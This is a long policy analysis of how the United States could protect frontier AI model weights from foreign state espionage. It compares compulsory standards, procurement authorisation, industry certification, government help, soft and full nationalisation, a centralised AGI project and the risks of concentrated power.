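The requirements can be detailed instructions or goals. Instructions are easier to follow and check, but they may not suit a particular site. A rule that every building storing chemicals needs a fence makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on the building would do more. A goal such as "keep intruders away from the chemicals" lets the university choose its own measures, but an inspector then has to judge whether they are good enough.

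That judgement would be especially hard for AI. Mitch and colleagues suggest, as an example of a goal, that a developer must prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or tampering with its model weights. An inspector who finds no sign of a theft can't tell whether the company has met this goal or a spy has left no trace, so he would need someone to attack the company as a state would.

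Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on the security of regulated firms to say which kind of regime protects best. They could see whether companies followed the rules, but often couldn't tell whether the rules kept attackers out.

### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues offer four models for AI, from a strict law to voluntary cooperation.

The strictest option is a law with compulsory standards. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into a regulator, under a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A developer that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to submit a security plan, undergo regular audits and let government hackers test its defences. It would also have to report any serious breach within 72 hours of discovering it.

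A company might have 30 days to fix a critical failure that inspectors found, or 90 days to fix a moderate one. Only a company that missed the deadline would pay a fine. The suggested fines start at $100,000 for gaps in documents or late reports, and rise to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core protections in place. Systemic failure or wilful negligence would cost at least $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day it continued. The law would cap the total at a share of the company's annual revenue, such as 2%. The regulator could also stop the company from training or deploying its most advanced models until it fixed the problem.

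The smaller fines look too low for companies of this size. In the invented example from the Gordon and Loeb model, raising security spending to the level the public wanted cost the company $461 million more and cut its expected losses by only $180 million. That company would be about $270 million better off ignoring the rule and paying a $10 million fine. The daily fines would outweigh this advantage after about eight weeks. But because no fine is due until a deadline has passed, a company could wait for an inspector to catch it and only then comply. A halt to training would be a much stronger threat than a fine to a company whose rivals are only a few months behind.

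A more basic limit is that even full compliance with Mitch and colleagues' strictest model wouldn't answer the argument against relying on companies. Their footnotes suggest that the basic requirements could match SL3 and the tougher ones SL3 or SL4. The strictest model would therefore aim to stop most of a state's routine operations but not the OC5 operations in the argument's first premise. This is understandable, since RAND had concluded a year earlier that SL5 was not yet possible.

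The second model uses the government's buying power. The White House budget office would tell agencies to use AI only from authorised developers, and an office that already approves cloud services would run the scheme. That office would first decide how sensitive the government's data was. A government-accredited private assessor would then test the developer's security, and the developer would submit a plan showing how it met the requirements. An authorisation might last two years. A company that didn't correct its failures would lose its authorisation and could no longer sell to federal agencies.

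This scheme would require SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. That is stricter on paper than the compulsory law, but probably no company could qualify today. A company can also give up federal business. Anthropic lost the government as a customer in February 2026, yet investors bought $81 billion of its shares less than nine months later. Losing an authorisation would do much more harm to a company that depended on defence work.

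Federal agencies can use leading models through approved cloud services even though the developers don't have to apply the full set of security controls to the systems where they build the models. A spy who wants the weights can attack those systems instead, so the scheme would need to close this gap.

In the third model, AI companies would regulate themselves through a consortium. Its committees would write standards, accredit outside auditors, certify developers and settle disputes. Government officials could attend but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the audits. The consortium could punish a member only by withdrawing its certificate and publishing the reasons.

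Mitch and colleagues think this would be a weak incentive. They say that even industry-led regimes depend on powers that governments have authorised. That is clearly true of electricity but less so of payment cards, where shops have to accept the card networks' terms because they can't take cards without them. An AI consortium would have similar power over its members if the large cloud companies refused to host uncertified developers. But Google is itself a frontier developer, and the large cloud companies all earn a great deal from the developers they would be turning away.

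The fourth model leaves security to the companies and offers them government help. It has no binding standards and no penalties.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
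| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

Mitch and colleagues' ratings are judgements, and nobody has tried any of the four models on frontier AI. In a second table in their study, they rate the burden of industry certification as moderate, which is hard to reconcile with its top mark here. They also rate the models as alternatives, although a government could both impose compulsory standards and help companies meet them.

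### What a government can provide

A variation on the earlier invented example shows why the combination matters. Suppose private spending alone can't bring the chance of a theft below 20%, and state help would lower this minimum to 10%. The table shows the remaining chance of a theft.

| | No state help | State help |
|---|---|---|
| The company spends what suits it | 25% | 15% |
| Rules make it spend what the public wants | 20.5% | 10.5% |

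In this case, state help alone does more good than security rules alone, because the company can't remove most of the remaining danger by spending its own money.

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, partly to find out what help companies needed. The results are less complete than the researchers wanted, because some federal experts were reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over.

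One way the government can help companies is by sharing intelligence. An industry expert said that it shares too much technical detail that companies can find on their own, and too little about which states are targeting them and how seriously. An executive deciding whether to spend billions on security needs to know whether a foreign intelligence service has made the company a priority, and no rule can make a company discover this. Agencies could give some employees security clearances and brief them in secure rooms, but those employees couldn't tell most of their colleagues what they learned. Agencies could also write short unclassified summaries that leave out how they got the information.

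Government agencies and AI companies can usefully share threat information in both directions. If an agency warned of a campaign of false emails against AI companies, each company could search its own network for traces and report what it found. The agency could then combine the reports and detect an operation that no single company had recognised. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre to pool such intelligence. But companies hardly used several bodies that the government founded for sharing information about cyberattacks, so Mitch and colleagues would first ask AI companies what they want to know. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 17% of the security staff who used threat intelligence named industry sharing groups as their main source.

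Government hackers could also test a company's defences. A typical private test lasts two or three months, whereas a team from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, spent eight months imitating a state's attack on a civilian government department. Some government testers know from classified reports what foreign services are currently doing, and they have practised on isolated networks like those that SL5 would need. Requiring companies to hire private testers wouldn't give those testers this knowledge. Even government testers couldn't test everything, such as whether an employee would give in to threats against his family.

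Companies have reason to hesitate before accepting such a test, because it could expose their trade secrets or lead to more regulation, and any spy who stole the final report would learn where the company was weak. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with tests in which the attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders. Demand for government testers already exceeds supply, and CISA's team lost staff in early 2025.

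The third kind of help is vetting. The government could extend its security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts, but only American citizens can get them. It could also investigate people without granting clearances, which would let it check foreigners too but would require new legal powers. Or a company could submit names and receive a pass or fail for each. Chemical plants once had to submit names for checks against the terrorist watchlist, which found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

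Pressure for some kind of vetting is growing. Mint's *AI national security threat* quotes Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First and wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. Many of the industry's best researchers come from abroad, so excluding all foreign nationals might harm the United States more than espionage does.

It is also uncertain how many cases vetting would catch. Linwei Ding stole Google's files, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, is accused of recording OpenAI's meetings. No public evidence ties either man to a foreign intelligence service, so a search of intelligence files might have found nothing on them. Vetting would be more useful against someone a foreign service had recruited before he applied for the job.

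The president could order some of this help without Congress, because agencies already brief and test defence contractors for free. Feldman and colleagues address their proposals to him rather than to legislators. But offering help doesn't protect a company that refuses it, and the company with the weakest security may be the least willing to let government testers examine it. A government could provide intelligence and vetting only to companies that meet an agreed level of protection, which would give them a reason to accept rules they might otherwise resist.

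### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 some AI companies were asking to be regulated. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It proposes that Congress require developers to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, hire an independent auditor every year and report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. The Commerce Department's testing centre would also have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise.

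OpenAI would give the government a great deal of information about its models, but the testing centre couldn't stop a release. It would recommend changes, and the company would decide what to do and publish its response. If the centre missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the company could go ahead without penalty. The federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

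Amodei's November proposal went further by combining mandatory tests with government power to block unsafe models, which deals better with a reckless company. The difference between the two proposals matters less for protection against spies, because a foreign service can steal a model that is never released to the public. To prevent theft, a regulator needs power over how companies train and store models. Mitch and colleagues would provide that power by giving the regulator the right to suspend training.

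OpenAI partly covers this problem, since it also wants certified outside experts to examine large developers periodically, whether or not they are releasing a model. The examinations would include the developers' security and the powerful models they use only internally. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI later asked governments to require better security from the services that host models as well. Developers keep weights on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a rule for developers alone could leave some copies with weaker protection.

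*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated on 17 November, would have the government define the hazards instead. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on a scale of AI hazards, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It would be modelled on the Energy Department's classification of nuclear hazards.

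Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. The framework compares this with the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to oversee weapons production. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

An examiner who is present all year would see more than an auditor who visits once. He might notice that engineers had been sharing passwords, or that the company had removed a protection because it slowed a training run. But he would also be one more insider whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, so the government would have to vet examiners at least as carefully as the company's own staff.

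These proposals differ on who should make the final decision, but they all assume that outsiders should check companies' claims. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, note that people used to see government testing and rapid development as opposed. That division has weakened now that leading companies are asking for tests, and the dispute is increasingly about what should happen when a company fails one.

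### What the law requires now

None of the main American laws on frontier AI sets a level of protection against foreign states. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. Each developer chooses its own protections and decides which attackers they should stop. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company that plans to spend hundreds of billions on computing.

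California's duty to report critical safety incidents is also narrow, covering the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury. A spy who quietly copied the weights would probably cause neither for a long time, so the developer might not have to tell the state even if it noticed the theft. OpenAI's proposed reporting rule has no such condition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 share the core of California's approach. OpenAI based its list of federal requirements on these three laws, and the list does not specify a class of attacker either. A company that promised SL2 and delivered it might comply with such laws and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

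The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment that holds them, and a company that fails to provide it can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders such as criminals, and any other attackers they expect.

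A developer that expects attacks by foreign intelligence services should therefore plan for them. But the code doesn't require every developer to expect such attacks, and it doesn't set a security level such as SL4. OpenAI has signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed still has to meet the AI Act's requirement another way.

Federal measures have been mostly voluntary for companies. The executive order of June 2026 lets the director of the NSA designate systems as "covered frontier models" after secret tests of their hacking ability, according to the National Law Review. Developers can then cooperate with the government under protected agreements. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they fix software flaws. Conner wrote in October that it was unclear which models the administration's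 unpublished framework covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for strengthening the order so that the country doesn't have to take the results of such powerful systems on "institutional faith".

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't require protection against states or anyone else. An audit could still help if it tested a company's security thoroughly and the board acted on the results.

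In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern agents that do harm without instructions. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so such incidents fall outside the document's main purpose. Some of the practices, such as strict limits on which outside addresses a system can contact, would also hinder spies.

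A binding federal law has become more likely since the November elections. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that would be difficult for a broad AI law, but he suggests that popular measures, including a requirement to stop the theft of model weights, might get 70 or more votes in the Senate. He is campaigning for such laws and may be too hopeful, but protecting American models from China could plausibly attract more Republicans than a general power to block releases.

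### Box-ticking, slow rules and weak agencies

A cybersecurity expert warned Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid rules can treat compliance as a checklist and assume that completing it has made them secure. This matters more against a state than against a criminal, because a criminal may move on to an easier victim, while a foreign service that wants one company's model will search for whatever the checklist left out. The best remedy is to judge a company partly by whether skilled testers can break in, although this again depends on how many such testers the government has.

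Standards can also be slow. Mitch and colleagues found that existing standards lacked detail on several of the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4, such as monitoring how people and programs use the weights. NIST now writes quick early drafts to speed up its work on AI, but a hasty standard may commit companies to a method that soon turns out to be poor. Regulators could set goals and leave the methods to companies, as they do for chemical plants. But the department in charge of those plants let its guidance go out of date, so this approach still needs an agency that keeps its guidance current.

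Another objection is that security rules favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and security teams. Many defence start-ups with fewer than 50 employees say that the Pentagon's security requirements make it hard to win contracts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want new AI rules to avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies. A compulsory standard reduces the disadvantage to cautious developers, because it makes careless companies pay for protection that careful ones already have.

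It can do well on the second if it covers only the frontier. The compulsory model of Mitch and colleagues would need to change to meet that condition, because its lowest tier covers all AI models below 10²³ operations. Even a small developer might have to register its model and meet basic requirements that Mitch and colleagues compare with SL3. Congress could easily exempt such models.

A threshold based on computing power also becomes less accurate with time. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take an eighth of that in two years. It would then fall into the middle tier, where companies don't have to defend against states. This is reasonable if only the newest models need such protection, but a model that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous as before. The hazard scale in *A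 Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would handle this better if agencies could measure the hazards reliably.

A stronger objection is that the agencies themselves are weak. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, adds that CISA and NIST's database of software flaws have backlogs and funding problems, and that the government has dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose investigation had pushed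 Microsoft to improve.

More money would solve part of this, and the amount needed would be fairly small. The health department has to oversee more than a million organisations, but an AI security regulator would deal closely with only a handful of companies. Ten times the centre's current budget would be $100 million, less than a quarter of what the company in the invented example spends on security. Hiring would be harder, because the people needed could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

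Money also wouldn't make the regulator independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear officials there could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more attention and funding. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a company might also fear that an administration would use security inspections to punish it for criticism. The Senate-confirmed board that Mitch and colleagues propose would offer some protection. OpenAI's version would give an administration less power to abuse, since the centre couldn't block anything, but a company with poor security would also have less to fear.

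## State control of frontier AI development

Security rules leave a company's managers in charge of what it builds. Other proposals would move some or all of that control to the state, from a 5% shareholding to confiscation. State control helps keep spies out only if the state uses it to make models and ideas harder to steal, or to supply something the company couldn't get.

### Soft nationalisation

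Soft nationalisation is growing state control over companies through contracts, orders, equity or vetoes, without full ownership. The argument for expecting it is that a government doesn't need to own a company to get what it wants. A government that fears foreign hackers could vet the staff, station monitors inside the company and restrict who buys the model, while the company continues to sell chatbots. It would probably start with mild measures and go further as its fears grew. Google and Microsoft would also be very hard to take over, because they have built AI into the rest of their business. The forecast that governments will stop short of full ownership is less convincing if officials come to believe that superintelligence is close, since a frightened government may accept expense and disruption that seem absurd today.

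The American government has already used several of these measures. In January 2024, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump ended that requirement a year later. His June 2026 order asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

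Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline that same month because of compulsory export restrictions that officials imposed on the company, according to Inc. Russia. Restricting who may use a model can prevent misuse, but it doesn't protect the weights, which stay on the same servers.

In June, Trump also said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Altman then suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Anthropic's 5% would be worth about $48 billion at its May valuation of $965 billion.

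In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation rarely starts with a seizure. He counts shareholdings, subsidies and dependence on public contracts as nationalisation, so by his definition it has already begun. He points to the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, and to reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam, a state-supported AI company. He worries that a government will be less willing to investigate a company it partly owns. He would therefore put the government's shares in a separate fund, cap or suspend their voting rights, and either refuse board seats or give them to independent trustees.

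These are sensible protections against abuse, but they would also make the stake useless against spies, because a shareholder who can't vote can't insist on a shielded data centre. With voting shares, the government could insist on one, but it would then have money at risk whenever a security delay threatened revenue.

Another proposal is a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions advocates who want governments to hold such vetoes for threats to public safety. Vetoing the training of a dangerous model in an insecure building would make spying harder. However, Congress could give a regulator the same power by law, with limits on its use and a right of appeal.

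Government pressure on a company can also weaken security. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. Trump said he had "convinced" the board. Cook (2026) writes in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* that the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board, which the Pentagon denies. The administration feared that Huang's absence would seriously set back the United States in its race with China. Whether or not the allegation is true, officials in a race can put speed ahead of counterintelligence, just as executives can.

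Nobody outside the administration knows how much control over frontier AI development it intends to take. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027.

### Public AI beside the private companies

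A government could also build AI itself. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the government own and run data centres and hire staff to train models there, while private companies kept developing their own. The government would also regulate those companies somewhat like railways. For example, it could stop one firm from controlling chips, cloud services and models together, and make cloud providers serve all customers on equal terms.

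Part of the case for public AI is that a contractor might withhold a critical product because its leaders disagree with the government. Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, asked when a major technology firm had ever done this (Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*). Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions for the Pentagon in 2026 is close to an example, although the company offered to help the Pentagon change supplier.

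Lockwood's stronger objection is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public servants to be "more affordable" and "mission-driven", but Lockwood replies that nobody with the necessary skills is affordable by a typical taxpayer's standards. He expects the government to keep losing its best people to industry unless it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports them.

He also thinks Sitaraman and Pascal overlook an arrangement that already works. At Oak Ridge, an Energy Department national laboratory, a private contractor runs the site and technology companies build the supercomputers. A secure AI laboratory could work similarly, with the government owning the site and setting the security rules while the contractor hires scientists outside the civil service. Laboratories run this way already protect American nuclear weapon designs.

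A public laboratory would help protect private ones only indirectly. Officials who had run one could test the SL5 requirements on a real system before imposing them on anyone, and companies would find it harder to mislead these officials about what was possible. But if companies kept building models as good as the government's, a foreign service could still steal from whichever developer had the weakest security, and the public laboratory would be an additional target.

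A public laboratory that built only models for national defence and codebreaking would also be easier to isolate. It wouldn't have to sell to the public, so it could keep its models off the internet, as SL5 requires. Kim compares AI with the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that Congress created after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories. Advocates of a similar body for AI want it to help manage defence and codebreaking models, among other things.

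Sitaraman and Pascal's rules for private companies could make security slightly worse. SL5 needs chips, buildings and software designed to work together, which is easier for a company like Google that designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Forcing such a company to split up would add suppliers, and each supplier gives spies another way in.

### A single national project

A centralised project would put frontier AI development under one command. Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the leading AI companies and the cloud providers, perhaps under defence contracts. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The state would command the project, but the companies' owners could keep their shares.

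The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave this idea official support in November 2024. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking. The measures it proposed were milder than the name suggests: multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. These measures would pay several companies to work faster without merging them, and neither would make a model harder to steal.

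Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make a merged project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether there should be one. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, looked at how government agencies and dangerous industries handle similar problems, and arrived at seven features:

1. Rapid reports to the project's leaders about dangerous capabilities, and protected ways for staff to dissent.
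2. Danger thresholds at which work must stop, and procedures for stopping it.
3. A board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project.
4. Specialised internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division that tracks rival states and plans for crises, including theft of the weights and a power grab from inside.
6. Research into ways of verifying international limits on AI.
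7. Limits on how far AI systems may take over the project's own research.

Much of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal comes from existing practice. American intelligence agencies have a system for urgent warnings called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse would likewise let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a designated senior colleague, though longer pauses would need approval from higher up. A supermajority of the board would have to approve before the project trained a model, refined it, used it internally or gave it access to more systems.

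Only the geopolitics division deals directly with foreign spies, and letting staff halt training could even help those spies. Delaying a rival's project normally takes a cyberattack, but an employee working for a foreign service could cause a delay by claiming to have seen something alarming. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this danger and suggests either requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour or letting staff only request a pause, with a compliance team quickly reviewing each request.

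The best security argument for a single project is that it would have no domestic competitor. In the earlier example of two companies, competition led both to skip a security delay. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar argument about safety, that a single project can adopt one set of thresholds without worrying that a less careful American company will overtake it. But the race with China would continue. She expects that a project that couldn't tell whether its model was safe might go ahead anyway for fear of falling behind. Such a project might also skip a security delay for the same reason.

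A single project would also make it easier for the state to help, since agencies could concentrate their vetting, intelligence and testing on one organisation. This matters when skilled testers are scarce. But agencies could also give most of this help to separate companies, so this isn't a strong argument for merging them.

### Full nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. He made the case on 30 October 2026 in a column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), and expanded on it three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), after readers mistook it for a call for a bailout. His reasons go well beyond espionage. He argues that a few untrustworthy "oligarchs" control AI, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction, that it threatens white-collar jobs, and that Anthropic's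 own researchers think it might kill everyone. He sees the question as one of sovereignty and writes that "the people must win".

These are reasons to take power away from the present owners, but they don't show that the government would guard the models better. They are also hard to reconcile with Ackerman's worry that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, because nationalisation would hand their models to the government that runs the security state. The administration in office might then use them in ways he would hate.

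The clearest security benefit of nationalisation is that a state laboratory wouldn't need customers, so it could keep its models isolated. Chinese companies then couldn't distill the models by training on their answers. The drawbacks would be serious, because businesses and the public would lose access to the best models, and the laboratory would lose both its revenue and what it learns from users. Since the benefit would come from ending sales, a government could get it without nationalisation by paying private companies to keep certain models off the market.

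### What the law allows

Ackerman says the Defense Production Act can be "the lever of victory". The Act grants several powers, and the one his argument depends on has expired.

| Power | Example | Possible use on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Put government orders first and control the distribution of scarce goods | Medical supplies during the pandemic | Give a state project first claim on chips |
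| Pay for or support production | Oil production and refining, October 2026 | Finance secure chips and data centres |
| Demand information from industry | Reports on AI safety tests, January 2024 | Require reports on security and thefts |
| Requisition property | None since Congress let the power lapse in 1953 | Seize data centres or equipment |

The Defense Production Act's financial power may be the most useful against spies, because secure facilities take years to build and companies have little reason to start early. Presidents interpret it broadly. Trump's oil memo declared petroleum production essential to national defence, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. A shielded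 data centre for frontier models would be much closer to the Act's original purpose than some of its past uses.

The first power in the table might come close to nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could direct so much computing equipment to a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would cost companies their business even though they kept their property. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A new statute could give a president that authority.

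The Act is also poorly suited to changing a model, because its regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that it doesn't supply a Claude without its usual refusals because no such product exists. The government would answer that retraining is a small change to an existing product, and no court has settled the question.

Even with a new statute, the government would have to pay. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, usually market value, for private property taken for public use. The Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would still have to pay if it seized only the weights or the training methods. At its May valuation, Anthropic alone would cost about as much as the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Ackerman's confiscation without payment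 would probably need a constitutional amendment.

The state might get control much more cheaply if an AI company ran out of money. Anthropic's cloud suppliers count on the huge sums it owes them, so a government might feel forced to rescue the company, and could demand board seats in return. Kalash opposes automatic rescues and wants governments to negotiate warrants and access rights before giving support. A rescue would also be a bad time to improve security, because the company would be losing staff and looking for savings.

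### Whether the researchers would stay

The government can buy or requisition computers, but it can't easily compel people to work for it. The Defense Production Act's priority rules exclude employment contracts, and California, where most leading developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, imagines the government coercing Anthropic. In this scenario, the government first forces the company to hand over an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then demands the newest model, finds that it refuses some military requests, and compels the company to retrain it. Employees work less hard and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four essential people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment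 researchers. Investors see a new political risk, and the company struggles to pay for computing. The government rescues it in exchange for control, but by then the best models come from elsewhere.

Events in 2026 tested the early part of this scenario, and investors kept buying into Anthropic despite its dispute with the Pentagon. This doesn't refute the later steps, because nobody forced Anthropic to retrain Claude. The scenario also leaves rival American companies free, so unhappy researchers can move to one of them. If a government project absorbed every leading developer, those researchers would have to go abroad, change fields or retire.

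Many of the core researchers could afford to retire. jhallard says a surprising proportion already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and care more about their mission and interesting problems than about another million. Confiscating the companies without compensation would be especially damaging because it would wipe out the shares that give other employees a financial reason to stay. A merger under contract, as Aschenbrenner imagines, could preserve both salaries and shares. Fear of a rival might also help with recruitment. Many scientists joined the original Manhattan Project because they believed Germany might build the bomb first, and some AI researchers have similar fears about China.

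Departures are a security problem as well as a loss of talent. Researchers who leave angry take their knowledge of training methods with them, and data centre security cannot prevent this. A government takeover that upset hundreds of researchers could leave foreign intelligence services with more potential recruits than they had before.

### One target instead of several

A merged project has fewer buildings, networks and suppliers to protect than four separate companies. But it is also a single target, so a foreign state can concentrate its effort on it.

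A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these two effects compare. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is the strength of the defence. Each of four companies has a defence of 1, and the hostile state divides its effort equally among them. If the companies merge into one project, their pooled defence is 4.

| State's total effort | Chance of robbing at least one of four companies | Chance of robbing the merged project |
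|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 50% |
| 6 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 96% |

For any given level of attacking effort, the merged project is safer than the separate companies. But if a hostile state would spend 1 unit on attacking the companies and 6 on attacking the project, the merger gains nothing. If merging only doubled the strength of the defence, slightly less than 3 units would cancel the benefit. RAND's budget ceiling for attackers rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, so a merger that turned routine targets into a top priority could easily make theft more likely.

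Whether to merge the companies therefore depends partly on how hard foreign states are already trying. If they are running OC5 operations against AI companies now, they can't increase their effort much, and a single well-defended project looks better. There is no public record of such an operation. But the models will probably be more valuable by the time anyone merges the companies, and foreign states might have made them top priorities anyway.

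The pooled defence is also an optimistic assumption. A project that kept all four companies' researchers and data centres would have just as many people to vet and buildings to guard. It would be easier to protect only if it closed sites and gave fewer people access, which would slow the work. A merger would also put the companies' best ideas in one place. Today someone who betrays OpenAI can't reveal much about how Google trains its models, but someone in a merged project might know both companies' methods.

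Announcing such a project could provoke rivals. If the United States put its AI companies under military command, Chinese leaders might expect the result to be a weapon and respond with more espionage, sabotage or a crash programme of their own. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the project's leaders to prepare for sabotage attempts and threats of military action as the project nears its goal. The government couldn't hide such large data centres from satellites, so attackers would know where they were.

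Defenders of a government project can reply that China already treats AI as a strategic priority, so the provocation may add little. They can also say that a government running the project could slow it down as part of a bargain with Beijing, which competing companies would find difficult. Both replies are plausible, but they work best if the government says openly that it wants to keep the option of slowing down. The commission's language about racing would make that hard for anyone in Beijing to believe.

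### The danger of concentrated power

Even a project that kept out every spy could do great harm if the people in charge used it against their own country. *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. It describes the effect of centralisation on security as unclear, partly because the government could help several companies without merging them. It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

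When there are several developers, no group has a model far better than everyone else's. Rivals can help the public detect or defend against abuse, and a company can refuse an order. A single state project would remove those checks and give the best model to the institution that already controls the army and police. If the model also replaced the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, very little would restrain the person directing it. The public learned of Anthropic's refusal, but it might never learn of an order given to the staff of a secret state project.

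Abuse of the project's power counts toward *C*, the harm that an arrangement itself causes. Suppose a merger cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If an abuse would be as bad as a theft, the merger is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of abuse by less than 20 points. If an abuse would be ten times as bad, the limit is 2 points. A factor of ten may not be too high, because the United States might lose a lead of some months through a theft, whereas a permanent seizure of power could end its democracy.

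Aschenbrenner replies that governments are better restrained than companies. That is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one chief executive, but a weaker one against leaving it to several competing companies that have to obey the law.

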